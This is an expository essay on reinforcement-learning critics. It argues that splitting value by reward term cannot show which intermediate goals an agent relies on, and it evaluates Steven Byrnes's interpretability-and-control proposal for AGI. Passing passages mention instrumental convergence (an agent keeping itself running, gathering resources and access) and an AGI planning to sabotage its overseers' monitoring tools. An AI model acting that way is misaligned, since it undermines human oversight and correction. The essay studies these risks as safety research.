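# Why splitting value by reward source cannot label instrumental subgoals

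## Rewards, learned values, means and ends

Reinforcement learning methods train a system, called the agent, by giving it numerical rewards for what it does. As well as learning how to act, many agents learn to estimate how much reward each situation will bring in the long run. When the reward is a sum of several terms, such as one for deliveries and one for cleaning, designers can have the agent learn a separate estimate for each term. An observer can then see which term makes a situation attractive, but may not see how the agent gets from that situation to the reward, whether through a charged battery, a key, or nothing in between. It is also unclear whether the estimates would look any different if the agent had come to value the battery for its own sake.

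### States, rewards and value

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), a book-length overview of the field, defines the standard vocabulary in full. At each step the agent is in a *state*, a description of its situation. It takes an *action*, moves to a new state and receives a *reward*, a single number. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to pick actions. In the simplest setting, the state contains everything relevant to what happens next, so how the agent got there makes no difference. All the examples below use this setting, and in them the agent receives its reward when it arrives in a state.

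Later rewards count for less. The *discount*, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1, and every step of delay multiplies a reward by it. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if the agent's next move earns it, as 9 if it comes one step later, and as 8.1 if it comes two steps later. The *value* of a state is the total future reward that the agent can expect from it, with this weighting:

V(s) = E[ r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + … ]

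E is the average over chance, r₁ is the reward on the next arrival, r₂ is the reward on the one after, and so on. The reward for arriving in s is already past, so it does not count. The value of an action is the expected total if the agent takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. State values and action values both depend on the policy, since a state from which one agent goes on to collect a reward may be worth nothing to an agent that turns the other way.

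The discount factor γ affects how well values guide an agent. Murphy uses a corridor of three states with a goal at the bottom that gives a reward of 1. If γ is 0, only the last step into the goal has value. If γ is 1, going up and going down from the middle state are worth the same, because the agent can always turn round and reach the goal eventually, so it can't use the values to choose between them. If γ is 0.9, the shorter route has the higher value.

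The *critic* is the learned part of an agent that estimates value. The *actor* is a policy that learns alongside a critic. A critic can be a table with one entry per state or, in any problem of realistic size, a neural network.

Nobody has to add up an endless series to train one. Everything after the first reward in the sum is just the value of the next state, one step delayed. This gives the Bellman equation, in which s′ is the next state and r the reward for arriving there:

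V(s) = E[ r + γ V(s′) ]

Temporal-difference (TD) learning turns the equation into a procedure. After each move the critic compares its old estimate for the state just left with the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the state just entered, and it shifts the old estimate towards that target:

V(s) ← V(s) + η [ r + γ V(s′) − V(s) ]

The learning rate η sets how far the estimate shifts. At η = 1 it jumps all the way to the target.

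### How value moves back along a chain

In a simple example, an agent always goes from state A to B to C to the goal. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for reaching any other state. All estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9 and η is 1.

| | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After run 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After run 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| After run 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

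In the first run, only C's estimate changes, because only the move out of C earns a reward. In the second run, the agent leaves B, receives no reward, and reaches C, whose estimate is now 1, so B's estimate rises to 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. In the third run, A's estimate rises to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Murphy traces the same three numbers in the corridor, where the agent sometimes moves back up and learning takes a little longer.

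The critic updated A using its own estimate for B, which had come from its estimate for C, so the update for A did not use the reward at the goal. Updating one estimate from another is called *bootstrapping*. It lets the critic learn from every move instead of waiting for the end of a run. If the values are stored in a table and the policy is fixed, the estimates converge to the correct values under fairly mild conditions, though with neural networks they can diverge.

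After training, the critic stores only the number 0.81 for A. It would store the same number if the run ended at B with a reward of 0.81, or at C with a reward of 0.9. The number therefore doesn't show whether a reward is one, two or three moves away, or what the agent passes through on the way.

The route disappears because value is a sum, and a sum does not record how it was reached. This happens with or without bootstrapping. The main alternative, Monte Carlo estimation, waits for the run to finish and updates each state from the rewards that actually followed. It would arrive at 0.81 for A after one run, and it too would store only that number. Bootstrapping also makes each estimate depend on the next one down the chain, so if the estimate for B is wrong or out of date, the error passes to A.

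### Means and ends

In the chain, C earns no reward but has the highest value of the three states. It is a *means*, a state or event that matters because of what it leads to. The goal is an *end*, a state or event that earns reward in itself. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026), a review of how animals and people acquire their ends, makes the same distinction. An outcome is an end if and only if it has a non-zero entry in the reward function, though an outcome with a zero entry may be a means. Some things are both, such as running for a person who enjoys it and also does it for health.

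A planner that reasons from a model of the world can easily keep means and ends separate. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, from the online collection Read the Sequences, a shopper who wants chocolate pockets the car keys to drive to the supermarket. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate, the shopper puts the keys down and phones for a pizza, because the keys were worth having only while the shopper believed they would lead to chocolate. Yudkowsky treats a stored value for a means as a computational shortcut, which the planner must sometimes discard to work out the consequences again. A critic of the kind described above consists of stored values and has no model for recalculating them, so it has to make the trip to learn that the chocolate is gone.

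Confusing means with ends can lead to very bad outcomes, as Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show with a three-state example in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. The agent spends most of its time in a common state that gives a reward of 0 and is slow to leave. From there it can reach an instrumental state with a reward of −1, and from that a terminal state with a large reward M, after which it returns to the common state. It can also choose to stay in the instrumental state. The best policy passes through the instrumental state, collects M and starts again. Now suppose the designers' reward function wrongly credits the instrumental state with M/20 because people value being there. If M is large and the common state is slow enough to leave, the agent maximizes this faulty reward by staying in the instrumental state forever. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the worst possible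 result.

A much smaller mistake than M/20 suggests can cause the same collapse. Marklund and colleagues consider faulty rewards that are a weighted mixture of the true reward and the value function, with weight β on value. They prove that for any fixed β above zero, the collapse occurs if M is large enough and the common state is slow enough. The theorem covers only this example. They expect similar trouble wherever the rewarding states are hard to revisit and some low-reward state on the way to them is easy to stay in, but they leave a general proof to future work. In their example, the fault is in the reward function before the agent has learned anything. A critic that assigns the wrong value to a means while its reward function is correct has a different fault, although the behaviour could look much the same.

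### Means that many goals share

Bostrom's (2012) instrumental convergence thesis, from *The Superintelligent Will*, is that certain intermediate goals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The clearest example is staying operational. An agent that is still running later can still act on its goal, so it has a reason to keep running even if its designers gave survival no weight. Resources are also useful, since matter, energy and computing power can serve almost any project. Access, meaning keys, passwords and permissions, is useful too because it keeps options open.

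Researchers disagree about how strongly real agents will tend towards these means. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines a well-known formal argument by Turner and colleagues. In their example, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down for good. Shutdown leads only to itself, and most reward functions favour avoiding such states because they rule out every other option. This supports the claim that agents will tend to stay operational. Turner and colleagues also extrapolate from their results to the conjecture that such agents will accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they don't argue for it at length. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, responds to two sceptical philosophers, Gallow and Thorstad, and finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals. But Tarsney also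 proves that in many situations nobody can rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its final goals, so the idea makes no predictions in those situations.

An agent may have two reward terms, and the same battery may serve both. Someone examining the agent's critic then can't work out which means the agent relies on just from knowing which reward a state's value comes from, or work out the reward just from knowing the means.

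### Terminalized value

*Terminalized value* is value that a means keeps after it stops leading to the reward that gave it that value. An experimenter can test for it by breaking the link between the means and the reward, making sure the means earns no reward of its own, and measuring the value again, from either the critic's estimate or the agent's choices. If the means is still useful for something else, some value should remain, so only the excess over what the means is now actually worth counts as terminalized.

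Psychologists have run this kind of check on rats. Rigoli describes a 2005 experiment by Parkinson and colleagues in which rats learned that a visual cue came before sugar water. The experimenters then gave them the sugar with lithium chloride, which made them sick, so the sugar lost its appeal. When the rats later got a lever that produced only the cue, they still pressed it. Rigoli concludes that the cue had become valuable in itself. In an older study by Rescorla, rats learned that a light came before food and then that a tone came before the light. After the experimenters devalued the food, the rats stopped responding to the light but kept responding to the tone.

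TD learning would predict something like the first result. The rats met the bad sugar without the cue, so nothing between learning the cue and pressing the lever gave them a reason to revise a stored estimate of the cue's value. Rats that repeatedly meet such a cue without food gradually stop working for it, which psychologists call extinction. Even then, the value may still be stored, because extinguished responses to a signal can return when the animal meets the signal in a new place. Rigoli considers it an open question whether the same holds for cues that animals work to obtain.

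Any report of terminalized value should therefore include how much experience the agent has had since the link broke. An agent that stores its value estimates will ordinarily keep the old value until it has had a chance to discover the break. It is much more worrying if the value survives many unrewarded visits, because learning could have removed it by then.

The idea is often used more loosely. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Terminal Value* applies it to people, whose attachment to friendship, status or curiosity once served genetic fitness and is now an end in itself. But no person ever received fitness as a reward, so the check cannot be applied here. Game-playing agents that collect more keys than they can use are a closer match.

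### A warehouse robot

A small example makes the competing proposals easier to compare. A warehouse robot has two reward terms, one for parcels and one for cleaning, and its total reward is their sum. The discount is 0.9. From its starting position it can do one of three things:

- go to the charger and then deliver a parcel, for a parcel reward of 10;
- fetch a key and then deliver a parcel, for a parcel reward of 10;
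- sweep the floor, for a cleaning reward of 9.

Delivering and sweeping both end the episode. The robot gets no reward for reaching the charger or the key. A lamp lights whenever the robot charges, but the lamp has no effect on anything.

The value of each first action is the reward on arrival plus 0.9 times the value of the state where the robot arrives.

| First action | Reward on arrival | Value of the state reached | Value of the action |
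|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | 0 | 10 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Fetch the key | 0 | 10 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Sweep | 9 | 0 | 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9 |

All three values are 9, so a critic that stores one number per action cannot distinguish the end from the two means, or the means from each other. Splitting value by reward term at least separates the 9 for cleaning from the 9s for parcels.

The example includes the lamp because it is easy to mistake for a means. Whenever it is lit, the robot is in a state with value 10 and reward 0, so by those two numbers the lamp looks as much like a means as the charger does. Yet a robot with a broken lamp delivers its parcels just as well. High value without reward therefore suggests that some feature of the state may be a means, but does not prove that any particular feature is.

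The robot example also shows terminalized value in a critic. Suppose fallen shelving blocks the way from the charger to the delivery bay, so charging now leads to no reward and its correct value is 0. With a learning rate of 1, the robot's next trip to the charger leaves the value of charging at 9, because the critic's value for the charger itself is still 10. The charger's own value drops to 0 only when the robot tries to go on and fails. A second trip would then lower the value of charging too. But fetching the key and sweeping are also worth 9, and if the robot settles on either, it never makes the second trip and the value of charging stays at 9.

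## The case for splitting value by reward source

Since the warehouse robot's reward is the sum of a parcel term and a cleaning term, its designers can give the critic the two terms separately and have it learn one estimate for each. The result is a *reward-split critic*:

| First action | Parcels | Cleaning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Fetch the key | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Sweep | 0 | 9 | 9 |

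The totals are still equal, but an observer can now tell sweeping apart from the other two actions. The method also suits many agents outside the classroom, because their rewards are already sums. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an agent that played the video game Dota 2. Its reward was the sum of more than ten quantities, including net worth, kills and deaths.

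### Why the parts add up to the whole

Write p for the parcel reward at each step and c for the cleaning reward. The value of a state is then

V(s) = E[ (p₁ + c₁) + γ (p₂ + c₂) + … ]

= E[ p₁ + γ p₂ + … ] + E[ c₁ + γ c₂ + … ]

= V_parcels(s) + V_cleaning(s)

The second line reorders the sum and uses the fact that the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, which holds even if time spent on parcels leaves less time for cleaning. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, prove the same for action values, with any finite number of terms and a weight w on each:

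Q(s, a) = w₁ Q₁(s, a) + w₂ Q₂(s, a) + …

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s. Each reward term can be an arbitrarily complicated function of the situation, but the total reward must be a weighted sum of the terms.

TD learning updates each estimate in the usual way, using that estimate's own reward and its own prediction for the next state. The two updates add up to exactly the update that an ordinary critic would make. If the critic is a table, its totals match those of an unsplit critic after every move, so the observer gets the extra information without changing how the robot acts.

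The proof requires both estimates to describe the same policy, because both averages in the second line run over the same possible futures.

### One policy for every estimate

A well-known method, the Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA), breaks this condition by design. *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) describes a neural network with a separate output, or head, for each reward term. Each head learns how much of its own term the agent could earn by pursuing that term alone, and the agent takes the action with the highest sum across heads. This was meant to speed up learning, since one term usually depends on only a few features of the situation. It succeeded, and HRA scored above human level on the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man, but the paper acknowledges that acting on the summed values is not generally optimal for the whole task.

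Suppose the robot can also wait for one step at its starting position. The parcel head values waiting at 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, because the robot could still charge and deliver afterwards. The cleaning head also values it at 8.1, because the robot could still sweep. Waiting therefore scores 16.2, while each of the useful actions scores 9, so the robot waits, faces the same choice again, and waits forever. Each head's estimate is correct for its own reward, but the sum counts both rewards, and the robot can collect only one because delivering and sweeping each end the episode.

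Juozapaitis and colleagues found an HRA agent doing almost exactly this. Their Cliffworld is a small grid with cliffs, a monster, gold bars and treasure, and taking the treasure ends the episode. The agent stood directly below the treasure and walked into a wall until time ran out. Its treasure estimates were about right, but it also predicted some gold for every action that did not end the episode. The gold head computed value as if the agent would go back for the gold, while the treasure head computed it as if the agent would take the treasure.

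*Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) had already provided a remedy. In its design, each reward term has a subagent that reports its action values to an arbitrator, which picks the action with the highest sum. The subagents learn by Sarsa, a form of TD learning that updates from the action the agent actually takes next, even if a subagent would have preferred another. All the estimates therefore describe the same policy, and the agent as a whole learns the best policy. Russell and Zimdars also warned that separate Q-learning by each subagent, the rule HRA later used, leads to worse behaviour overall.

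Sarsa has a drawback for explanation. Agents usually make some random moves during training to explore, and designers switch these off afterwards, but Sarsa's estimates describe the agent with the random moves included. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore use a third rule, decomposed reward Q-learning, which updates every estimate from the next action with the highest total value.

| Method | Next action used in each update | Agent that the estimates describe |
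|---|---|---|
| HRA | The best for that term alone | A different agent for each term |
| Q-decomposition with Sarsa | The one the agent takes | The agent in training, random moves included |
| Decomposed reward Q-learning | The one with the highest total | The agent acting on its best overall estimate |

When values are stored in a table and the standard conditions for Q-learning hold, each estimate provably converges to the value of its own reward term under the best overall policy. In Cliffworld, neural-network versions of the second and third methods came very close to the correct split values, while HRA's estimates stayed far off.

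Fatemi and Tavakoli (2022), in *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning*, use the third rule within a broader family of algorithms, but they warn that the estimate for a single term does not represent the expected return from that term. They reason that the agent chooses its next action by the total, so no estimate solves a Bellman equation of its own. The warning seems too strong once the policy has settled. By the theorem of Juozapaitis and colleagues, the estimate is then the future reward that the agent will get from that term if it keeps following the same policy. The warning does apply during training and when options tie. For example, under the third rule, waiting is worth (8.1, 0) to a robot that would charge next and (0, 8.1) to one that would sweep next, and both robots are acting optimally.

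### Explaining a choice term by term

With correct estimates for each term, an observer can ask why the agent prefers one action to another. The *reward difference explanation* of Juozapaitis and colleagues subtracts one action's list of values from the other's. Subtracting the values for sweeping from those for charging gives (9, −9). Charging is better for parcels and worse for cleaning by the same amount, so the robot is indifferent. Subtracting the values for fetching the key from those for charging gives (0, 0).

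With many terms, the full list of differences gets hard to read. The *minimal sufficient explanation* cuts it down to the terms that decide the matter. Suppose a larger robot has five reward terms and prefers delivering a parcel now to waiting until morning, with these differences in value:

| Reward term | Delivering now minus waiting |
|---|---|
| Parcels | +6 |
| Punctuality | +4 |
| Tidiness | +1 |
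| Energy cost | −7 |
| Wear | −1 |

The differences add up to +3. The disadvantages of delivering now total 8, and the first half of the explanation is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs them. Parcels alone give only 6, but parcels and punctuality together give 10. The second half shows why both are necessary. Without punctuality, the smaller of the two, only 6 would remain, and the energy cost of 7 is enough by itself to outweigh that. The explanation therefore includes parcels and punctuality on one side and energy cost on the other, and leaves out tidiness and wear. If one action is better on every term, both halves are empty.

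### What designers have found with it

Juozapaitis and colleagues' most interesting result comes from Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. The reward includes a bonus for landing safely and penalties for crashing and using fuel. It also includes *shaping rewards*, which designers add to guide learning. Here they reward the craft for staying upright, moving slowly, approaching the pad and touching the ground with its legs. Near the pad, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most, the minimal sufficient explanation contained the shaping terms for speed and distance. The same was generally true elsewhere. The agent landed well, but the rewards for the real task hardly affected its decisions.

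Moving slowly near the ground is a means to a safe landing, and the designers made it an end by rewarding it. The split could show how much the agent relied on moving slowly because that behavior had its own reward term, which the warehouse robot's battery does not have.

The split also exposed a training error. The HRA agent had large positive estimates for terms that can only be negative, such as the penalty for speed. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this to the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights. It had produced small positive values early on, which bootstrapping then amplified. A single total would probably have hidden the error, since a positive total is not unusual.

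The method's inventors ran these demonstrations themselves, with no comparison group of engineers working without it. But MacGlashan and colleagues later reached a similar view of Lunar Lander with a different algorithm. They added one critic output per reward term to soft actor-critic, a widely used method for training an actor and a critic together, and measured each term's *influence*, which is how much removing the term from the total would change the next adjustment to the agent's action. A term that gives the same reward whatever the agent does can supply most of a state's value but have no influence. Across ten training runs, the shaping terms for position, angle and velocity kept a large influence, which the researchers interpreted as possible over-reliance on shaping.

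They also used the split to repair agents. In Lunar Lander, the estimates for most terms matched the rewards that followed, but the landing estimate went flat after touchdown. The landing reward came many steps later, and the agent's observations did not change in between, so the critic had no input showing how close the reward was. After the researchers added a timer to the observations, the typical error in the landing estimate over the last 25 steps fell from 5.61 to 1.05, and the estimate's correlation with the true return rose from 0.52 to 0.996.

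In a harder task, a two-legged robot had to cross obstacles, and early in training it tended to stand still. The influence measure showed that the penalty for falling dominated its decisions. Starting that penalty's weight at 0.01 and raising it gradually to 1 got the robot moving forward sooner. Total value alone would have been low in both tasks, and it would not have shown an engineer that one needed a timer and the other a smaller penalty.

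### Whether it helps people who did not build the agent

In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), Septon, Huber and colleagues tested the split on online participants, 127 in a highway-driving study and 159 in a Pac-Man study after screening. Each participant had to work out the priorities of several agents, for example whether a car put more weight on speed or on staying in the right-hand lane. The researchers independently varied which moments participants saw (the agent's most important ones or a random sample) and how they saw them (as short videos or as still images with bars showing the value from each reward term).

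In both studies, participants who saw the bars identified the agents' priorities correctly more often than those who watched either kind of video, with p-values between 0.014 and 0.018 for driving and below 0.001 for Pac-Man. Showing important moments rather than random ones made a significant difference only among participants who watched Pac-Man videos. One of the driving agents earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, so its priorities were hard to separate. Participants identified that agent's priorities correctly 55% of the time with bars and important moments, 44% with bars and random moments, and 26% and 18% with the corresponding videos. The bars did not make participants more confident or satisfied than the videos did.

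This is good evidence that people can read a split value, but it covers a narrow skill. Participants had to rank reward terms, and the bars displayed those terms. Septon and colleagues suggest that the method may have been too well suited to the task. Nobody asked participants about means, such as eating a power pill so that the player can eat ghosts. The agents also used HRA-style heads, each updated separately, so the bars showed the numbers that determined the agent's choice, but not necessarily accurate forecasts of what the agent would earn.

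### How researchers use it now

Reward splitting has become the standard way to explain an agent's action by the reward it should bring. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers from 2024 or earlier and finds ten that explain actions by their expected reward. Eight of the ten split the reward, but most researchers who do so evidently think the split is not enough on its own, since six of those eight papers combine it with something else. The additions include a summary of the agent's policy, a sequence showing what would have followed a different action, and, in work by Rietz and colleagues, a hierarchical policy that adds the agent's current subgoal.

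Robotics researchers use split critics to improve training. *Reward-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trains a walking robot with one critic head per reward term and avoids HRA's mistake by updating every head using the shared policy's action. *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (2025) also keeps a value estimate for each term and has a language model write rules for reweighting the terms during training.

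Language models can also do the splitting. In *TalkToAgent* (2025), a language model reads the program that computes an agent's reward, picks out the meaningful components and rewrites the program to report each separately. The system can also divide a value by time, to show when the agent expects each reward. Automating the split is convenient, but it makes the choice of components easy to overlook. Van Seijen and colleagues point out that the same reward can be divided in infinitely many ways that all add up correctly. Two observers who divide it differently would see different explanations of the same agent.

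### A proposal for safety

Steven Byrnes's 2021 essay *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control* applies the idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Byrnes expects such a system to have a learned value function that scores its thoughts and plans, and sees two problems with using a single score.

The first problem is that the score doesn't show why the AGI values a thought. If an AGI is thinking about its own thought processes, the score is high whether it is planning to sabotage its overseers' monitoring tools or just trying to think more efficiently. Byrnes adds that an ideally rational agent keeps final and instrumental goals separate, but in a brain or a brain-like AGI "it's all mixed up".

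The second problem is that learned values take time to adjust after the reward changes. Byrnes imagines that an alien removes a person's desire for the respect of people they admire. If the person had become a football fan only to fit in with friends, they would still watch football for some time, because the loss of reward has to pass back through a chain of learned values. Designers who had just removed a dangerous term from an AGI's reward would not want to wait for that. One commenter objected that only agents relying on stored values have this problem, because an agent that plans with a model, like the shopper with the car keys, would adjust at once.

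Byrnes's solution is a reward-split critic, which estimates value separately for each reward term. The system adds up the estimates whenever it compares options, and its policy learns from the total as before. Overseers can see which reward term was the "ultimate source" of a thought's value, however indirect the path between them. They can also set a term's weight to zero, and the system will immediately evaluate its options without that term.

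The robot example shows both abilities. The 9 for charging appears under parcels although the parcel reward comes a step later, and it would still appear there if the chain were twenty steps long. If the designers give parcels a weight of zero, the totals for charging and fetching the key become 0, the total for sweeping is 9, and the robot sweeps on its next move. With an unsplit critic, the robot would have to make unrewarded deliveries before its values for charging and fetching the key fell.

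However, Byrnes goes too far in writing that the AI would calculate values as if the deleted term had never existed. MacGlashan and colleagues note that split estimates describe only the current policy, not what the agent could achieve after adapting to new weights. Suppose a robot's policy is to charge and deliver, and the value of waiting is (8.1, 0). Deleting the parcel term reduces that value to 0, but the correct value is now 8.1 because the robot can wait and then sweep. Setting a weight to zero immediately removes the unwanted reward from the critic's estimates, but the agent may need further training to learn the best policy for the remaining rewards.

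The policy also keeps its old habits for a while. Byrnes accepts this because he thinks any new and dangerous plan would almost certainly have to be evaluated by the value function, which would now give it a low score. That seems plausible for a system that evaluates its plans before acting, but much less plausible for one whose policy acts directly.

Byrnes guessed that the overhead would be a few percent. MacGlashan and colleagues found that training on the obstacle-crossing task slowed by 18%, from 174 steps per second to 142. With an extra procedure for balancing the terms, it slowed to 26 steps per second, though that version performed best overall across their eight benchmark tasks. Their networks were small and they did not optimize the balancing procedure for speed, so these figures may be a poor guide to the overhead in a large system. Still, "a few percent" looks optimistic if the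 balancing procedure is necessary.

How much an overseer learns also depends on how fine the terms are. A commenter on *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, by Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, makes the same two arguments as Byrnes and suggests thousands of terms, perhaps one for every word in the dictionary. A term for "battery" would be very useful to someone watching the robot. But the robot gets no reward for batteries, so the critic would have to compute that term by predicting something other than reward, which is a different way of splitting value.

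The split therefore only partly answers Byrnes's complaint about mixed-up goals. It separates one final goal from another and shows which of them an instrumental goal serves, but it does not separate final goals from instrumental ones. At the charger, delivering a parcel is worth (10, 0), and at the starting position, charging is worth (9, 0). Delivery is an end and charging is a means, yet both values are just amounts in the parcels column. An observer who also has the reward function can check that the charger itself gives no reward and conclude that its value must come from something later, but the same is true of the key, which is also worth (9, 0).

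## The case that the split hides the means

Charging and fetching the key both have the entry (9, 0), and there is a good argument that neither finer reward terms nor more training would separate them, because any estimate of future reward leaves out how that reward comes about. The argument is an inference from the equations behind reward splitting, not a published result, but *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) proves a closely related theorem about ordinary critics.

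### Each estimate loses the route

Once the policy has settled, each estimate in a critic like that of MacGlashan and colleagues obeys its own Bellman equation. For parcels it is

V_parcels(s) = E[ p + γ V_parcels(s′) ]

and cleaning has the same equation with c in place of p. Each is the ordinary Bellman equation with a narrower reward, so each estimate loses the route just as a single critic does. Charging and fetching the key both earn nothing on arrival and lead to states worth (10, 0), so both read (9, 0). The next state enters the equation only through its value, so the critic stores the same numbers for any two actions that earn the same rewards and lead to states with the same split values.

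Adding reward terms doesn't change this. With fifty terms, the critic would store fifty numbers for each action, and the two lists would still match if both routes earned the same rewards. If charging used more electricity and the reward included an energy term, the lists would differ, but the difference would reflect the extra electricity, not the robot's reliance on its battery.

Researchers can recover some of the lost information by splitting value by time. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, give the example of a drone that can fly down to collect four coins worth 1 point each or up to a treasure chest worth 4. With a discount of 0.95, the two moves are worth 3.52 and 3.26, but these values don't show that one move brings a series of small rewards and the other a single late one. Splitting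 by reward source separates coins from treasure but does not show when either will arrive. Their estimator predicts the next several rewards one by one, and *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) combines this kind of prediction with separate reward terms. But even predicting when each parcel reward will come would not distinguish the charger from the key, since both routes bring nothing on the first arrival and a parcel on the second.

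### No remainder for unsupported value

MacGlashan and colleagues compute the total value by adding together the estimates for each reward term, so the terms always account for the whole total, however wrong the individual estimates are. An overseer therefore cannot find value with no reward behind it by looking for a remainder.

Suppose the overseer adds a third column to the robot's critic, headed "other", for any value that belongs to neither parcels nor cleaning. The reward for this column is always 0. Its estimate starts at 0, and the target for every update is 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0, so the estimate stays at 0 even if the robot starts hoarding keys.

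A gap can appear if the designers forget one of the rewards. Soft actor-critic, the method that MacGlashan and colleagues adapted, gives the agent a bonus for keeping its actions varied, and they had to estimate the bonus separately to make the sum complete. Such a gap would show that a reward was missing, not that the agent had come to value a means for its own sake.

Splitting value exposes some errors, such as the impossible positive estimates for penalties in Lunar Lander. But a parcel value of 10 is possible, so an overseer could not spot a false one by looking for impossible values. Comparing estimates with the rewards that follow would catch the error once the robot had tried the means and earned nothing. This check is useful, but it also works on a critic with a single output.

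### The label outlives the link

Suppose someone changes the lock on the delivery bay. If the robot tries its old key, the door stays shut and the episode ends with no reward. The correct parcel value of holding the key is now 0, but the critic still stores 10. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first failed attempt changes the stored value to

10 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0 − 10) = 5

and each further attempt halves it again.

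| Failed attempts | Holding the key, stored | Holding the key, correct | Fetching the key, stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (10, 0) | (0, 0) | (9, 0) |
| 1 | (5, 0) | (0, 0) | (9, 0) |
| 2 | (2.5, 0) | (0, 0) | (6.75, 0) |
| 3 | (1.25, 0) | (0, 0) | (4.5, 0) |

The value of fetching the key falls more slowly because the robot updates that value when it reaches the key, before it tries the door again. The table is for a robot that keeps trying. If the robot gives up, any remaining error stays in place.

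The whole error is always in the parcels column. That column is accurate as history, since the robot did once use the key to earn parcels, but it does not show whether the key still leads to any. The size of the number does not show this either, because after one failed attempt the critic stores (5, 0), which would be the right value for a key that opened the door half the time.

Setting the weight on parcels to zero, the control Byrnes proposes in *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control*, would remove both the key's false value and the charger's sound value. Just after the lock changes, a weight of w gives each a total of 10w, so no weight can separate them.

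Byrnes designed this control for reward terms that turn out to be mistakes. When the lock changes, the reward function is still correct, so the designers have no faulty term to switch off.

### A proof of value ambiguity

Yau and colleagues wanted to explain an agent's action by the future states the agent expects to follow from it. They asked whether they could extract this explanation from a trained critic. Their Theorem 1 states that this is impossible in any decision problem with more than one optimal policy, because of what they call *value ambiguity*.

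The proof uses a very small problem. The agent makes two moves, each up or down, and receives an undiscounted reward only at the end.

| First move | Second move | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | 2 |
| Up | Down | 1 |
| Down | Up | 1 |
| Down | Down | 2 |

The agent can earn at most 2 after either first move, so both moves are worth 2. One optimal agent goes up twice and another goes down twice. The starting state is worth 2 to both, so nobody can tell from this value which route the agent expects to take. A method that always recovered the route would have to give two different answers for the same input. Yau and colleagues add that this rules out training a second model to predict an agent's behaviour from the behaviour of earlier agents with similar values.

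The proof does not establish everything the theorem states. If the robot could plug itself in with either of two grippers, it would have two optimal policies but would pass through the same places under both, so its route would not be ambiguous. The example in the proof does show that no method can recover the route in every problem, which is enough for the argument against the split.

Yau and colleagues prove the theorem for a single critic, but it extends to a split one. If all four rewards in the table are parcel rewards, the parcel estimate equals the ordinary value in every state, the cleaning estimate is 0 everywhere, and both first moves have the estimates (2, 0). Anyone who could recover the route from this pair could also recover it from the single number 2 by writing a 0 beside it, which Yau and colleagues proved impossible. The same argument holds for more reward terms, since each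 one would only add another 0.

The split does help if the routes end in different rewards. Suppose the rewards after going up first were for parcels and those after going down first were for cleaning. The first moves would have values of (2, 0) and (0, 2), and an observer who knew where the agent was heading for each reward could tell the routes apart. The split still hides the choice between routes that end in the same rewards. Yau and colleagues accordingly describe reward splitting as complementary to their own method, which records the states the agent expects to visit and can be combined with reward splitting.

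### Simulating the route

The theorem assumes that the observer has only the values. An observer who also has the agent's policy and a *transition model*, which predicts the state that follows each action, can simulate the agent and see which states it reaches.

*Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) builds explanations this way. In its example, an agent crosses a grid with a forest, traps and a monster. A user might ask why it goes up and then right, instead of right until it meets a wall and then up. The method constructs a policy that follows the user's suggestion, simulates that policy and the agent's own, and reports the consequences that differ. It translates the simulated states into concepts the designers chose in advance, such as being next to the forest or in a trap. If no transition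 model exists, the designers can train one.

Simulating the warehouse robot would immediately show whether it goes to the charger or the key. The route is therefore hidden only from someone who relies on the critic, and an overseer with full access to the robot can run the simulation instead.

Yau and colleagues reply that simulation shows what an agent will do, not what it learned to expect in training. The two can differ because of chance, biases in the learning method, or differences between the training and test environments. In the card game blackjack, for example, they trained one agent well and another on a small, fixed set of past games. The second agent stopped taking cards too early because it had learned to expect that another card would take it over the limit of 21. Simulating another card with the real odds would show the actual risk, but not the exaggerated one behind the agent's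 choice.

This reply is right about explanation, but it understates how useful simulation is for finding false values. If the robot fetches its old key after the lock changes, an accurate simulation shows it failing at the door and earning nothing. Comparing that result with a stored value of 10 reveals the error.

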